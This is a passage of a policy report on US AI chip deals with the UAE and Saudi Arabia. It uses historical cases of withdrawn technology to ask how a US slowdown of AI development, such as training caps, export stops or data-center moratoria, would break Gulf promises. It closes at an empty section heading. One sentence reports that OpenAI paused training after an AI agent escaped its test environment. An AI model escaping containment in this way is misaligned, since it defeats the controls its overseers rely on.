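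The European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to ship its compressors, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade. Washington cut some of the companies off from American goods in response, but Reagan lifted the controls in November, five months after extending them. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline. American exporters, including Caterpillar, lost business. Caterpillar's Japanese competitor Komatsu sold the Soviet Union pipelaying machines instead.

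American companies complained that foreign customers now doubted their contracts, and in 1985 Congress gave existing contracts some protection. A president could no longer use new foreign-policy export controls to stop exports under contracts or licences that predated them, unless he certified to Congress that a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to American strategic interests. The protection did not cover controls imposed for national security.

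The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed nearly all of the older statute without adding a general protection for existing contracts. G42's and Humain's contracts with Nvidia therefore have no such protection against a new export control. Congress could restore it, and Gulf buyers would have good reason to want that.

The pipeline dispute also shows the limits of export controls on goods made in other countries. The rule that gives BIS authority over chips made in Taiwan is similar to Reagan's controls on foreign products made with American technology. Reagan's controls failed because European governments wanted the pipeline and backed their companies. Taiwan has much less reason to defy Washington over chips for Abu Dhabi, so a ban on those exports would probably hold.

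### Fighter jets for the UAE and bombs for Saudi Arabia

The United States has already held back weapons from both Gulf states. Their experience is more relevant than India's in one respect, because many of the same officials and institutions would judge the United States again.

In November 2020, shortly after the UAE recognized Israel, the first Trump administration notified Congress of a $23.4 billion sale of up to 50 F-35 fighter jets, 18 armed drones and munitions. The two governments signed papers for the jets on Trump's last day in office. The Biden administration reviewed the sale and said in April 2021 that it would proceed with it, but wanted assurances about how the UAE would use the jets and protect their technology from China. Huawei's role in Emirati telephone networks was a major worry. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions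 on its sovereign use of the aircraft, and cost.

The United States never formally withdrew the F-35 offer but attached conditions that the UAE would not accept, so this is a weaker example of a broken promise than Tarapur. The UAE ordered 80 Rafale jets from France that same month. The two countries had discussed the Rafale for about a decade, so the F-35 dispute probably influenced the timing of the order more than the choice of jet. In early 2022 the UAE also announced that it would buy 12 Chinese training jets.

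The damage was slight outside military aircraft. The UAE continued to host American forces, and less than three years later G42 was giving up Huawei equipment to get American chips. To get chips, the UAE was willing to accept conditions about China that it had found too burdensome when buying jets. One plausible reason is that France could sell it an excellent fighter, while nobody offered a good substitute for Nvidia's chips.

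In February 2021, President Biden ended American support for Saudi offensive operations in Yemen, including "relevant arms sales". The administration held up deliveries of precision-guided bombs but kept supplying weapons it considered defensive. In August 2022, for example, it approved a possible $3 billion sale of Patriot missiles. It lifted the pause on bombs in August 2024, more than two years after a truce had largely stopped Saudi air strikes in Yemen.

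Relations were poor for much of that time, but it is hard to say how much withholding the bombs contributed. Biden had also criticized the crown prince over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In October 2022, a month before American elections, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers agreed to cut output by two million barrels a day against Washington's wishes. The Saudi government said its reasons were economic. In 2023 it bought combat drones from Turkey, perhaps partly as a hedge against American restrictions.

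Lasting harm to the United States from the pause is hard to find. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy a package of American arms worth nearly $142 billion, and by the end of the year it had a defence agreement and a partnership on AI. The pause was also narrow, and Washington kept sending the interceptors that protected Saudi cities, which helped limit any harm.

### What carries over to chips

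| Case | Had the partner broken its terms? | Who could replace the United States? | Lasting cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment, 1974 | No | Eurodif, Urenco, the Soviet Union | Loss of a near-monopoly, for several reasons |
| Tarapur, 1978–82 | Disputed | France, at Washington's suggestion | Distrust, and firmer guarantees in the next agreement |
| Soviet pipeline, 1982 | No, for the European firms | European and Japanese manufacturers | Lost sales, and legal limits on controls that have since lapsed |
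| F-35s for the UAE, from 2021 | No, but it refused new conditions | France, with a different jet | A lost sale |
| Bombs for Saudi Arabia, 2021–24 | Not a contract, but Washington objected to their use | Partly, other arms suppliers | Little that can be separated from other disputes |

No partner in these cases broke with the United States altogether. Each complained, looked for another supplier and kept cooperating where it still needed American help. The damage was mostly limited to the technology concerned. It was greatest for enrichment, where the customers were rich, already had some of the technology and could build a lasting rival. Political memory of the withdrawal lasted longest in India, where the United States had made its most precise promise and added a new condition afterward.

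In 1980, GAO urged similar caution about cause and effect. The American share of reactor exports outside the communist world had fallen below half in the years from 1974 to 1979, but disagreement over non-proliferation was only one of many factors, which also included technology and price. A foreign government that stops buying American products after a broken promise might have stopped anyway.

The first difference between chips and uranium is that chips become outdated much faster. A fuel shipment that arrives two years late still works as well in the reactor. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about every year, so a GB300 that arrives two years late is far behind the best chips on sale. A slowdown that Washington described as temporary could therefore deprive a Gulf company of much of what it had hoped to gain, particularly if rivals elsewhere kept receiving new chips. If the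 slowdown stopped everyone from getting better chips, the Gulf would be delayed without falling behind its rivals.

AI chips also have fewer suppliers than reactor fuel. France could take over supplying fuel to Tarapur within about a year because it already enriched uranium, but almost all of the best AI chips are American designs. This makes it harder for the Gulf to punish Washington by switching suppliers at once, though it also gives buyers a strong reason to support any alternative that becomes available.

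French fuel resolved the dispute at Tarapur because the United States wanted to obey its own law but did not object to India running two power reactors. A similar solution would be of little use in an AI slowdown. If Washington stopped chip exports because it thought advanced AI was dangerous, it could hardly help the UAE find the same computing power elsewhere. It would have to offer something different, such as money, air defences or priority when exports resumed. None of the five cases shows whether a partner would accept such a substitute.

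The five cases were chosen because the disputes are well known, so they also cannot show how often withdrawing technology is costly. Quiet delays that partners tolerated would rarely become famous, which makes the average cost look higher than it is. But a government that trusted Washington less might never propose a joint project, and nobody would record that as a cost. Two of the cases involve weapons, and buyers know that politics can affect weapons sales. The United States did not clearly accept the same limit on itself in any of the cases. In 1974, it instead gave every waiting American customer a firm contract, while more than half of the foreign ones got a conditional promise.

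## Which slowdown measures would break which promises?

A slowdown could cause a dispute like the one over Tarapur, or it could break none of the Gulf promises, depending on what Washington limits. A government can restrict what companies train, how many chips they buy, where they build data centers, or how they use the chips they have. The Gulf agreements cover only some of these activities.

### Six measures compared

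In the table below, a conflict is direct if Washington could not adopt the measure and still keep its promise. It is partial if Washington could do both but the Gulf partner would receive less, face a new condition or struggle to keep its own promises. It is absent if neither government made a promise on the subject.

| Measure | Promise it touches | Legal form of the promise | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
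| Limits on what US companies may train | Humain's plan with xAI to train Grok in Saudi Arabia | Company plan | Absent |
| Worldwide cap on large training runs | Continued UAE access to chips, if Washington made it depend on the cap; Saudi "national capabilities" | Political statements, probably non-binding | Partial |
| Stop to new chip exports | US help in launching 1 GW; supply of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia; G42's licence-free access | Texts that are probably non-binding; permissions BIS can withdraw; binding WTO rules | Direct |
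| Moratorium on new US data centers | The UAE's matching investment | White House statement, repeated by BIS | Partial |
| Limits on running installed chips | The Abu Dhabi campus as a service to the region | Commerce Department press release; company contracts | Partial, or direct if customers lose service |
| Joint agreement with China | None by itself | None | Depends on which of the other measures it includes |

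Limits on American companies' AI training might make Gulf data centers more attractive. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. If Congress limited training without mentioning work abroad, xAI could try to move a banned training run to its Saudi cluster. Washington would soon want to close that gap. It could extend the limit to American companies wherever they operate without breaking any promise, but holding back the chips would break one.

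G42 and Humain are foreign companies, so a worldwide cap on training would need their governments' consent. Washington could press for it by supplying chips only to countries that accepted the cap, but that would add a condition to the deal, as Congress did with India. In April 2026 the State Department tied the UAE's continued access to security requirements, but a limit on the size of Emirati models would be a different kind of demand. The cap would only partly conflict with the US commitment, because the UAE would keep receiving chips if it accepted, and nobody had promised that it could train models of any size.

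A moratorium on new American data centers would leave the UAE nowhere to build the ones it has promised to fund, which are to be at least as large as its own. In 2025 Washington reportedly held up chips for months because the UAE's money had not arrived, but under a moratorium it could not fairly withhold them over construction that it had itself forbidden. The UAE might keep its promise on paper by buying shares in existing data centers, though this would add no computing power.

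In the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that a state cannot rely on another state's failure to perform if its own illegal act caused that failure. A moratorium would probably be legal, and the matching promise is probably not binding, so the principle wouldn't strictly apply here. Emirati officials could still make a good political argument on the same grounds.

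Saudi Arabia would have less reason to object to a moratorium, because its pledge of almost $1 trillion has no matching formula and the money could go into other industries. But Humain's plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips includes some for data centers in the United States, and a moratorium might leave nowhere to install them.

Limits on running installed chips are harder to classify, because the UAE framework promises American help with a launch but nothing afterwards. Emirati officials could point instead to the US Department of Commerce's description of the campus as a regional platform for American cloud companies that could also serve the "Global South". Requiring operators to switch off most of the chips would defeat that purpose, but banning a few dangerous uses would not.

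### One campus, two measures

Suppose the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are running in spring 2027, with about 103,000 GB300s, and Washington then decides to slow AI development.

A slowdown measure might forbid any new training run above 10^25 operations, a threshold used in one of the bills before Congress. Nvidia could keep shipping chips, and the site could grow to its full gigawatt, with about 514,000 GB300s running models that existed before the cap. Emirati ministries and ChatGPT users would notice only that new models had stopped arriving. The United States would have kept its promise, which did not include finding customers for the campus. The UAE might still lose money, because cloud companies may rent less computing power when they have no new models to offer, and OpenAI had reportedly not signed a lease by September 2026.

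If Washington stopped chip exports instead, the site would stay at 200 megawatts, a fifth of its planned size. By Epoch AI's estimates, the other 800 megawatts would cost about $30 billion, including chips. G42 and its partners would lose what they had already spent on buildings, cooling and power for the missing chips, but they would not have to buy the chips themselves. Their loss would therefore depend on how far construction had run ahead of deliveries.

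The export stop would break the clearer promise, but without a separate rule to prevent it, the partly filled campus could still train models far above the threshold. A GB300 can perform about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 10^15 operations a second. If all 103,000 chips were used to train a single model, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 27 hours. A run ten times as large would take 11 days.

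To enforce a training cap, Washington would need a reliable way to check what the chips were doing, because the full gigawatt could perform 10^25 operations in less than six hours. Counting chips at the border is much easier, so officials might choose an export stop even if a training cap suited their purpose better.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities, temporarily pause advanced AI, and create a system of federal approval.

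The pause resembles the training cap in the example. It would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had published clear rules. After that, developers and sellers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Firms would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

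These measures would not stop Nvidia from shipping GB300s to Abu Dhabi. They could give Washington a say over each new model that American companies offer there, but the UAE has already accepted a campus whose computing power is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

The permanent ban is harder to assess because its effect depends on how officials read the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A regulator could plausibly apply this to models already on sale. The bill would also ban certain "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions or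 to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, though Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. If the magazine is right about the wording, American companies might have to withdraw models that people in the Gulf use now, and Stargate UAE could have half a million chips but few advanced models that its American operators could lawfully run. Even if Casar is right, those operators would be cautious about borderline cases because violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press).

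The bill could also lead to limits on chips. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would make export controls and international agreements part of US policy. The agreements would aim to prevent superintelligence from being developed "anywhere in the world", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. If Washington restricted chips only for countries that refused to join, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could keep their supply by signing, but they would then face a condition that neither accepted in 2025.

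The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti. It is still the most detailed guide to what an American slowdown law might contain. Apart from the possible export controls, its pause would do little harm to the Gulf agreements.

### The data-center moratorium

In March 2026 Sanders had introduced a bill that would harm those agreements much more. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States from the day it became law. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. A GB300 rack draws about seven times that much power, so the moratorium would cover any data center the UAE was likely to finance under its matching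 promise.

The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that provided for federal review of AI products before release, prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared the companies' wealth with the American public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers created union jobs without raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and that local communities could reject the centers.

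The bill's export section applies the same standards abroad by requiring the Commerce Secretary to prohibit exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of computing hardware for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia allows independent trade unions, so both would probably have to change their labor laws to qualify. The United States would not qualify either when the ban began, because the laws that would end its moratorium do not yet exist.

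The bill would cut off chip exports to the Gulf and block the UAE's matching investment on the same day. It has no exemption for existing contracts or for countries with AI agreements. Its export ban would override the BIS rule that lets G42 import chips without a licence. The ban also covers networking equipment and data storage systems, so operators in Abu Dhabi could struggle to replace parts in data centers already running. The bill would not require anyone to switch off or return chips already delivered.

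At first the Gulf states could hardly accuse the United States of favoring itself, because American construction would stop too and the export ban would apply to nearly every country. They would have a stronger case once Congress passed its laws and lifted the moratorium, because building could then resume in Texas while Abu Dhabi waited for the United States to accept Emirati law as comparable.

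Other lawmakers want the opposite for American partners. The Office of Sen. Banks (2026) promotes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip exports to adversaries but speed up exports to allies and partners for "trusted U.S. companies" that meet security and ownership standards. The act would control who gets chips, not the pace of AI development, so it is not a slowdown measure. It could make chip supply more secure for Microsoft or OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, but G42 might not benefit unless it became an American company.

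### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have proposed limits on AI models themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles, that the limits should evolve and that labs should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new capability threshold.

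For a common measure they suggested perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. (The calculation takes the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next, then the exponential of that average.)

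A limit on perplexity would apply to a finished model wherever its developer trained it, so it would not conflict with any promise about chips. The proposal is also not a slowdown in the sense used here until a government adopts it. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes's description of the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits seems too harsh, because OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped its test environment.

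The choice of measure could still matter to the Gulf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. If regulators agreed, they might prefer to limit something easier to count, such as training operations or chips. A limit on chips would probably break the Gulf promises, but a limit on training operations probably would not.

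### The talks with China

Talks between Washington and Beijing had produced no published limit on AI development by early December 2026. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described AI as a race the United States was winning, according to Roll Call.

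Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In China's account, AI should remain "always under human control". A channel for incidents or a promise of human control would not reduce anyone's supply of chips, so nothing announced so far conflicts with the Gulf agreements.

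A future agreement might go further, as some American politicians and executives want. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar statement in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

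Under the law of treaties, two countries cannot impose obligations on a third without its consent. The United States and China could still limit what the Gulf builds if both restricted chip exports. A buyer refused by Nvidia would probably turn to Chinese companies such as Huawei, but if China restricted exports too, the UAE would have almost nowhere else to buy advanced chips. This would make the slowdown more effective. It would also be more galling for Abu Dhabi, because G42 gave up its Chinese holdings to win American chips, and the United States would then be agreeing with China to limit them.

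A joint agreement would also help Washington with the Gulf, because Emirati leaders could accept a delay more easily if they knew that Chinese and American companies faced the same one. They would have much less reason to accept it if the agreement let the United States and China keep growing but stopped everyone else.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

Washington could start by applying the same rules at home and abroad, which would avoid the favoritism of the 1974 uranium cutoff and help the United States defend an export limit at the WTO. But an equal freeze would preserve the American lead, because the United States already has a large stock of AI data centers, while Stargate UAE had nothing running in mid-November 2026. Washington could soften this by letting the UAE finish the 1 gigawatt named in the framework before the freeze applied. The Gulf might also have to slow down months before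 any American company did, because BIS can stop exports overnight, while limits on American data centers would probably need an act of Congress.

Advance notice would help G42 avoid spending money on buildings for chips that would never come. The working group set up under the May 2025 framework is the natural place to give notice, and American officials could use the same meetings to explain their reasons privately. But G42 can import unlimited chips without a licence until April 2027, so an early warning would encourage it to buy as many as it could, as uranium customers did before the 1974 deadline. Washington could temporarily cap shipments when it gave notice, but the cap would itself be a partial export stop. The working group was also slow to start meeting, and Saudi Arabia has no equivalent.

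Exempting delivered chips would protect the money Gulf companies have already spent. It would also let American officials say, correctly, that no data center had been shut down. Spare parts and software updates would need the same exemption, or the chips would gradually fail. But companies that expected such a rule would have another reason to import early. 200 megawatts of exempt chips are also enough to train a large model in days, so the exemption would have to cover running models and exclude large training runs.

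Washington would need verification to enforce that distinction, and the Gulf states could take part. G42's pilot system, the Common Operating Picture, already shows US partners who is using its American chips. If the UAE helped design and run a wider system, it would have a role in the slowdown as well as being subject to it. If that system worked, Washington might also conclude that shipments could safely continue.

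Knowing who uses a chip doesn't establish whether that customer is training a model. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, and much of that work looks like ordinary use. A developer could also divide a large run among several sites to keep each part below the threshold. Cloud customers may object to inspectors seeing their work, and G42 could stop running its present system, which is voluntary. If China joined the slowdown, it would probably want its own inspectors before trusting a system run by the United States and the UAE.

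Compensation would be simpler to administer than inspections, but harder to get through Congress. Suppose G42 had finished the buildings and power supply for another 200 megawatts when exports stopped. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. At the reported price of about $1 billion for 35,000 GB300s, the chips would account for about $2.9 billion of that, leaving up to $4.7 billion for everything else, some of which G42 might not yet have bought. Congress would have to appropriate the money, and few members would want to defend spending American taxpayers' money on a company chaired by the national security adviser of a very rich state. Other buyers would ask for compensation too.

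The UAE has plenty of money, so until exports resumed it might prefer computing power in existing American data centers at a guaranteed price. This would keep Emirati services running and give some return on Emirati investment in the United States. It would not give the UAE computing power on its own soil, and it would take capacity from American customers when a slowdown might already have made it scarce. Washington could also suspend the matching promise for as long as its own rules prevented the UAE from building. That would cost almost nothing and remove the most obvious unfairness of a moratorium, though the buildings in Abu Dhabi would remain empty.

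The easiest opportunity to add slowdown terms comes on April 6, 2027, when the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire unless BIS acts. BIS could renew them with a clause that, in a slowdown, would limit training runs, reduce the delivery schedule or guarantee a minimum supply of chips for running existing models. If Washington later slowed AI development, it would be applying a term G42 had accepted rather than breaking what G42 took to be a promise. G42 would also know, before building the next phase, how many chips it could still expect in the worst case.

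There is little time to write such a clause, and BIS has not defined "American company". G42 may also restructure to satisfy Washington and feel cheated if BIS then makes a new demand. The clause would not cover Humain, which still depends on ordinary licences, or the eight American companies on the approved-entity list, whose approvals have no expiry date. If BIS imposed safety terms on G42 but let Microsoft and OpenAI import chips to the same campus without them, G42 could reasonably doubt that the terms were about safety.

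## Would the agreements make Washington less willing to slow down?

Safety terms in G42's approval would be useful only to a government that wanted the option of slowing AI development. The Gulf agreements could also affect whether Washington chooses to slow down. They might discourage a slowdown, because officials would have to disappoint two partners and the companies that sell to them. They might make a slowdown more effective, because Washington could extend its limits to data centers that depend on American chips. Or they might have little effect, if presidents care far more about China, voters and the economy.

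Few people have argued about this directly. Most writing on the agreements is about keeping chips from China, so anyone defending a position has to draw on arguments about other restrictions.

### Why the agreements might hold Washington back

Hussain (2026) is the closest this view has to a named advocate. In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a report for the New Lines Institute, an American think tank, Hussain argues that Washington should limit its chip restrictions on the UAE because American technology companies are straining to pay for new data centers and the UAE can provide some of the money. Hussain was writing about controls against diversion, but the reasoning would apply equally to a slowdown, since the UAE would have less reason to pay for American data centers if it received fewer chips.

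In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" won by whoever has more computing power, and he counts Gulf data centers built on American technology toward the American total. On this view, withholding a chip from Abu Dhabi also hurts the United States. Soliman also warns that newer AI chips soon overtake existing ones, so regulatory delays reduce the return on a data center. Investors could use the same argument against even a short pause.

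Nobody has published the full argument about a slowdown, so this is a reconstruction. Before May 2025, an official who opposed slowing down could cite lost sales and the race with China. The same official can now add that the United States would be letting down partners, one of which gave up Chinese technology and came under Iranian fire. The State Department has publicly supported Emirati access to chips, in a statement that reportedly called American commitments "ironclad". Nvidia could present its commercial interest as keeping the country's word. The general public would benefit most from a slowdown but would have no ambassador to press its case with the White House.

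The chip sales and Emirati investment are small relative to Nvidia's revenue and the industry's spending. At the reported price of about $1 billion for 35,000 GB300s, the unconfirmed quota of 500,000 chips a year would bring in about $14 billion annually. That is less than 7 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, which exceeded $200 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Hussain cites a McKinsey estimate that data centers worldwide could require $6.7 trillion by 2030. Emirati investment to match the entire 5-gigawatt campus would come to about $150 billion, or just over 2 percent of that. A slowdown that included American data centers would threaten much larger investments at home, and American companies would fight it even without the Gulf agreements.

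### Why they might give Washington leverage

In many Gulf projects, local governments own the land and buildings while American companies run the cloud services and control the AI models. Chavez calls this hybrid sovereignty and wants Washington to use its position to set security and governance rules. Chavez warns that without continued American leverage, the projects could use American technology while working against American interests.

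Chavez does not discuss a slowdown, but the argument might extend to one as follows. A common objection to slowing AI development is that the work would move abroad. If Washington limited training at home, it could require American operators in Abu Dhabi to obey the same limits and withhold G42's next chip delivery unless G42 cooperated. It could have done neither if the UAE had filled its campus with Chinese chips. On security, Hussain similarly argues that the United States could make each year's chip imports conditional on closer regulatory cooperation.

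BIS has since shown how such a condition might work. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the Diffusion Rule used for its caps. That is only about 200 to 300 GB300s, or three or four racks.

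The rule can also affect chips that have already arrived. Data centers that were serving such customers before November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS would struggle to take back a chip in Abu Dhabi, but it can threaten to block the next shipment. A slowdown rule could use the same method against data centers that carried out banned training runs. Such a rule might face a legal challenge, since Morrison Foerster already considers some of BIS's claims about existing data centers contestable.

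The threat of withholding chips gives Washington leverage only while the buyer expects more. Nvidia releases new chips every year, which helps Washington because a company with 2025 chips will want newer ones by 2028. But if Washington stopped all exports, a company that expected no more chips would have little reason to cooperate. Washington would probably have more influence over Gulf data centers if it kept exporting some chips.

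### Why they might matter little

A skeptic could reply that Washington has put security concerns ahead of its friendship with the UAE before. In 2006 DP World, Dubai's state-owned port operator, bought a British company that ran terminals at several American ports. The Bush administration had approved the purchase, but members of both parties objected on security grounds. President Bush threatened a veto, arguing that blocking the deal would send a bad signal to friendly countries. A House committee voted 62 to 2 to block it anyway, and the next day DP World promised to transfer the terminals to an American owner. US–UAE free-trade talks stalled soon afterward and never produced an agreement, but military cooperation continued.

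The UAE is much closer to the White House now than it was then. Still, the diplomatic argument was not enough to save a purchase of port terminals, so it would probably not outweigh a serious fear of AI.

The agreements are also only a small part of the reason the United States has not slowed down already. Trump describes AI as a race that his country is winning, and the Republican-controlled Congress was unlikely to pass the Sanders bills regardless of the UAE's views. If an AI disaster or an agreement with China changed those politics, objections from two Gulf governments would be a minor obstacle.

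### Has anyone cited the agreements against a restriction?

Between May 2025 and early December 2026, no official or company appears to have publicly opposed a safety slowdown by citing American promises to the Gulf. This is weak evidence that nobody would, because Congress has never come close to passing a law to require one.

Officials have made similar arguments about other controls. When BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it complained that the rule had given dozens of countries "second-tier status". In July 2026 it justified letting the UAE receive chips without a licence partly by saying this was consistent with the May 2025 framework. Officials could easily cite the same framework to oppose stricter rules.

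The November 2026 rule is a better test, because BIS was tightening controls and had to choose which countries to restrict. It added licence requirements for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS added no Gulf state, even though a source had told Reuters in January 2025 of organized chip smuggling from the UAE as well as from Malaysia and Singapore.

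The UAE's agreement may have protected it from the new licence requirement, but BIS may also have trusted the monitoring system that G42 had begun using. The limit on serving Chinese companies applies in the Gulf as it does elsewhere. A general AI partnership seems to offer little protection, since Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, a month before the UAE, and still became subject to the licence requirement.

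### Did the July 2026 rule end the debate?

A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule would leave no more room for debate within the administration. Licences for companies such as G42 had been contentious partly because they might serve Chinese customers. Other departments could raise that worry each time a supplier applied for a licence, but suppliers no longer have to apply when the buyer is on the approved-entity list.

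The former official was therefore right about individual shipments but not about policy. Four months later, BIS issued the November rule to address the same worry about Chinese customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, BIS had not written the rule, which the fellow had never seen happen before. If the fellow was right, the debate had moved to other parts of the government. The administration still has to decide whether to renew G42's approval, how to treat applications involving MGX, and how many chips to license for Humain.

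The November rule may also have ended the licence requirement for selling the most powerful chips to unlisted Emirati companies. BIS had been controlling those sales through the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia is still in D:4, but the UAE left that group in July. Unless BIS kept a separate requirement for the UAE, unlisted Emirati companies could now buy those chips without a licence, and G42 would lose little if its approval expired in April. BIS probably did not intend this, since it would make the approved-entity list it wrote in July largely pointless.

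The July rule makes a quiet slowdown harder. Previously, officials worried about AI safety could have delayed exports to G42 by holding up its suppliers' applications. To delay exports before April 2027, they would now have to propose a rule change and defend it.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress has moved toward stricter controls despite the chipmakers' objections. By early December 2026, its leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The table is based on Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

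| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Fewer Chinese customers; possibly congressional review of some sales |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad | Washington could check more easily whether chips had left |
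| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment | Chinese companies would find it harder to replace Nvidia |

Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow (2026) reported that month in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government had denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains. Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the provisions on China, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

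Nvidia won a similar fight in 2025, when it had White House support and got Congress to drop another Banks bill, the GAIN AI Act. In 2026 the lobbying seems to have failed. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, agreed to include them in the defence bill. That bill was not yet law on December 5, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

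The fight is evidence that chipmakers can't reliably block restrictions they dislike. It is weaker evidence about the Gulf agreements, because the published arguments were about China. None of the three bills would limit how much AI anyone builds or cut off the region. But together they would make a later slowdown easier to enforce in the Gulf, because Washington would know more about where the chips were and Gulf buyers would have fewer alternatives.

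### Did Nvidia's troubles affect Gulf supply?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in mid-November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a business associate whom American policymakers suspected of ties to the Chinese government. Huang disputes that the associate was a Chinese asset. By December 3, when senators questioned him about chip smuggling, he was chief executive again.

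There is no public evidence that Nvidia or BIS cut deliveries to the Gulf during those weeks. Soliman told Hancock that Huang's departure was unlikely to threaten the existing partnerships, though it might slow them somewhat. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts, check more carefully who used its chips, and announce fewer big new deals.

The political effect was larger. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) described the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative John Moolenaar also used the moment to press for chip controls in the defence bill. On November 30 Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to adopt software that can track their processors for US government audits. The requirement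 might cover both Humain and G42's cloud company, Core42. They probably lost no chips over the affair, but they may have to accept closer monitoring.

### What could the Gulf states do if supply stopped?

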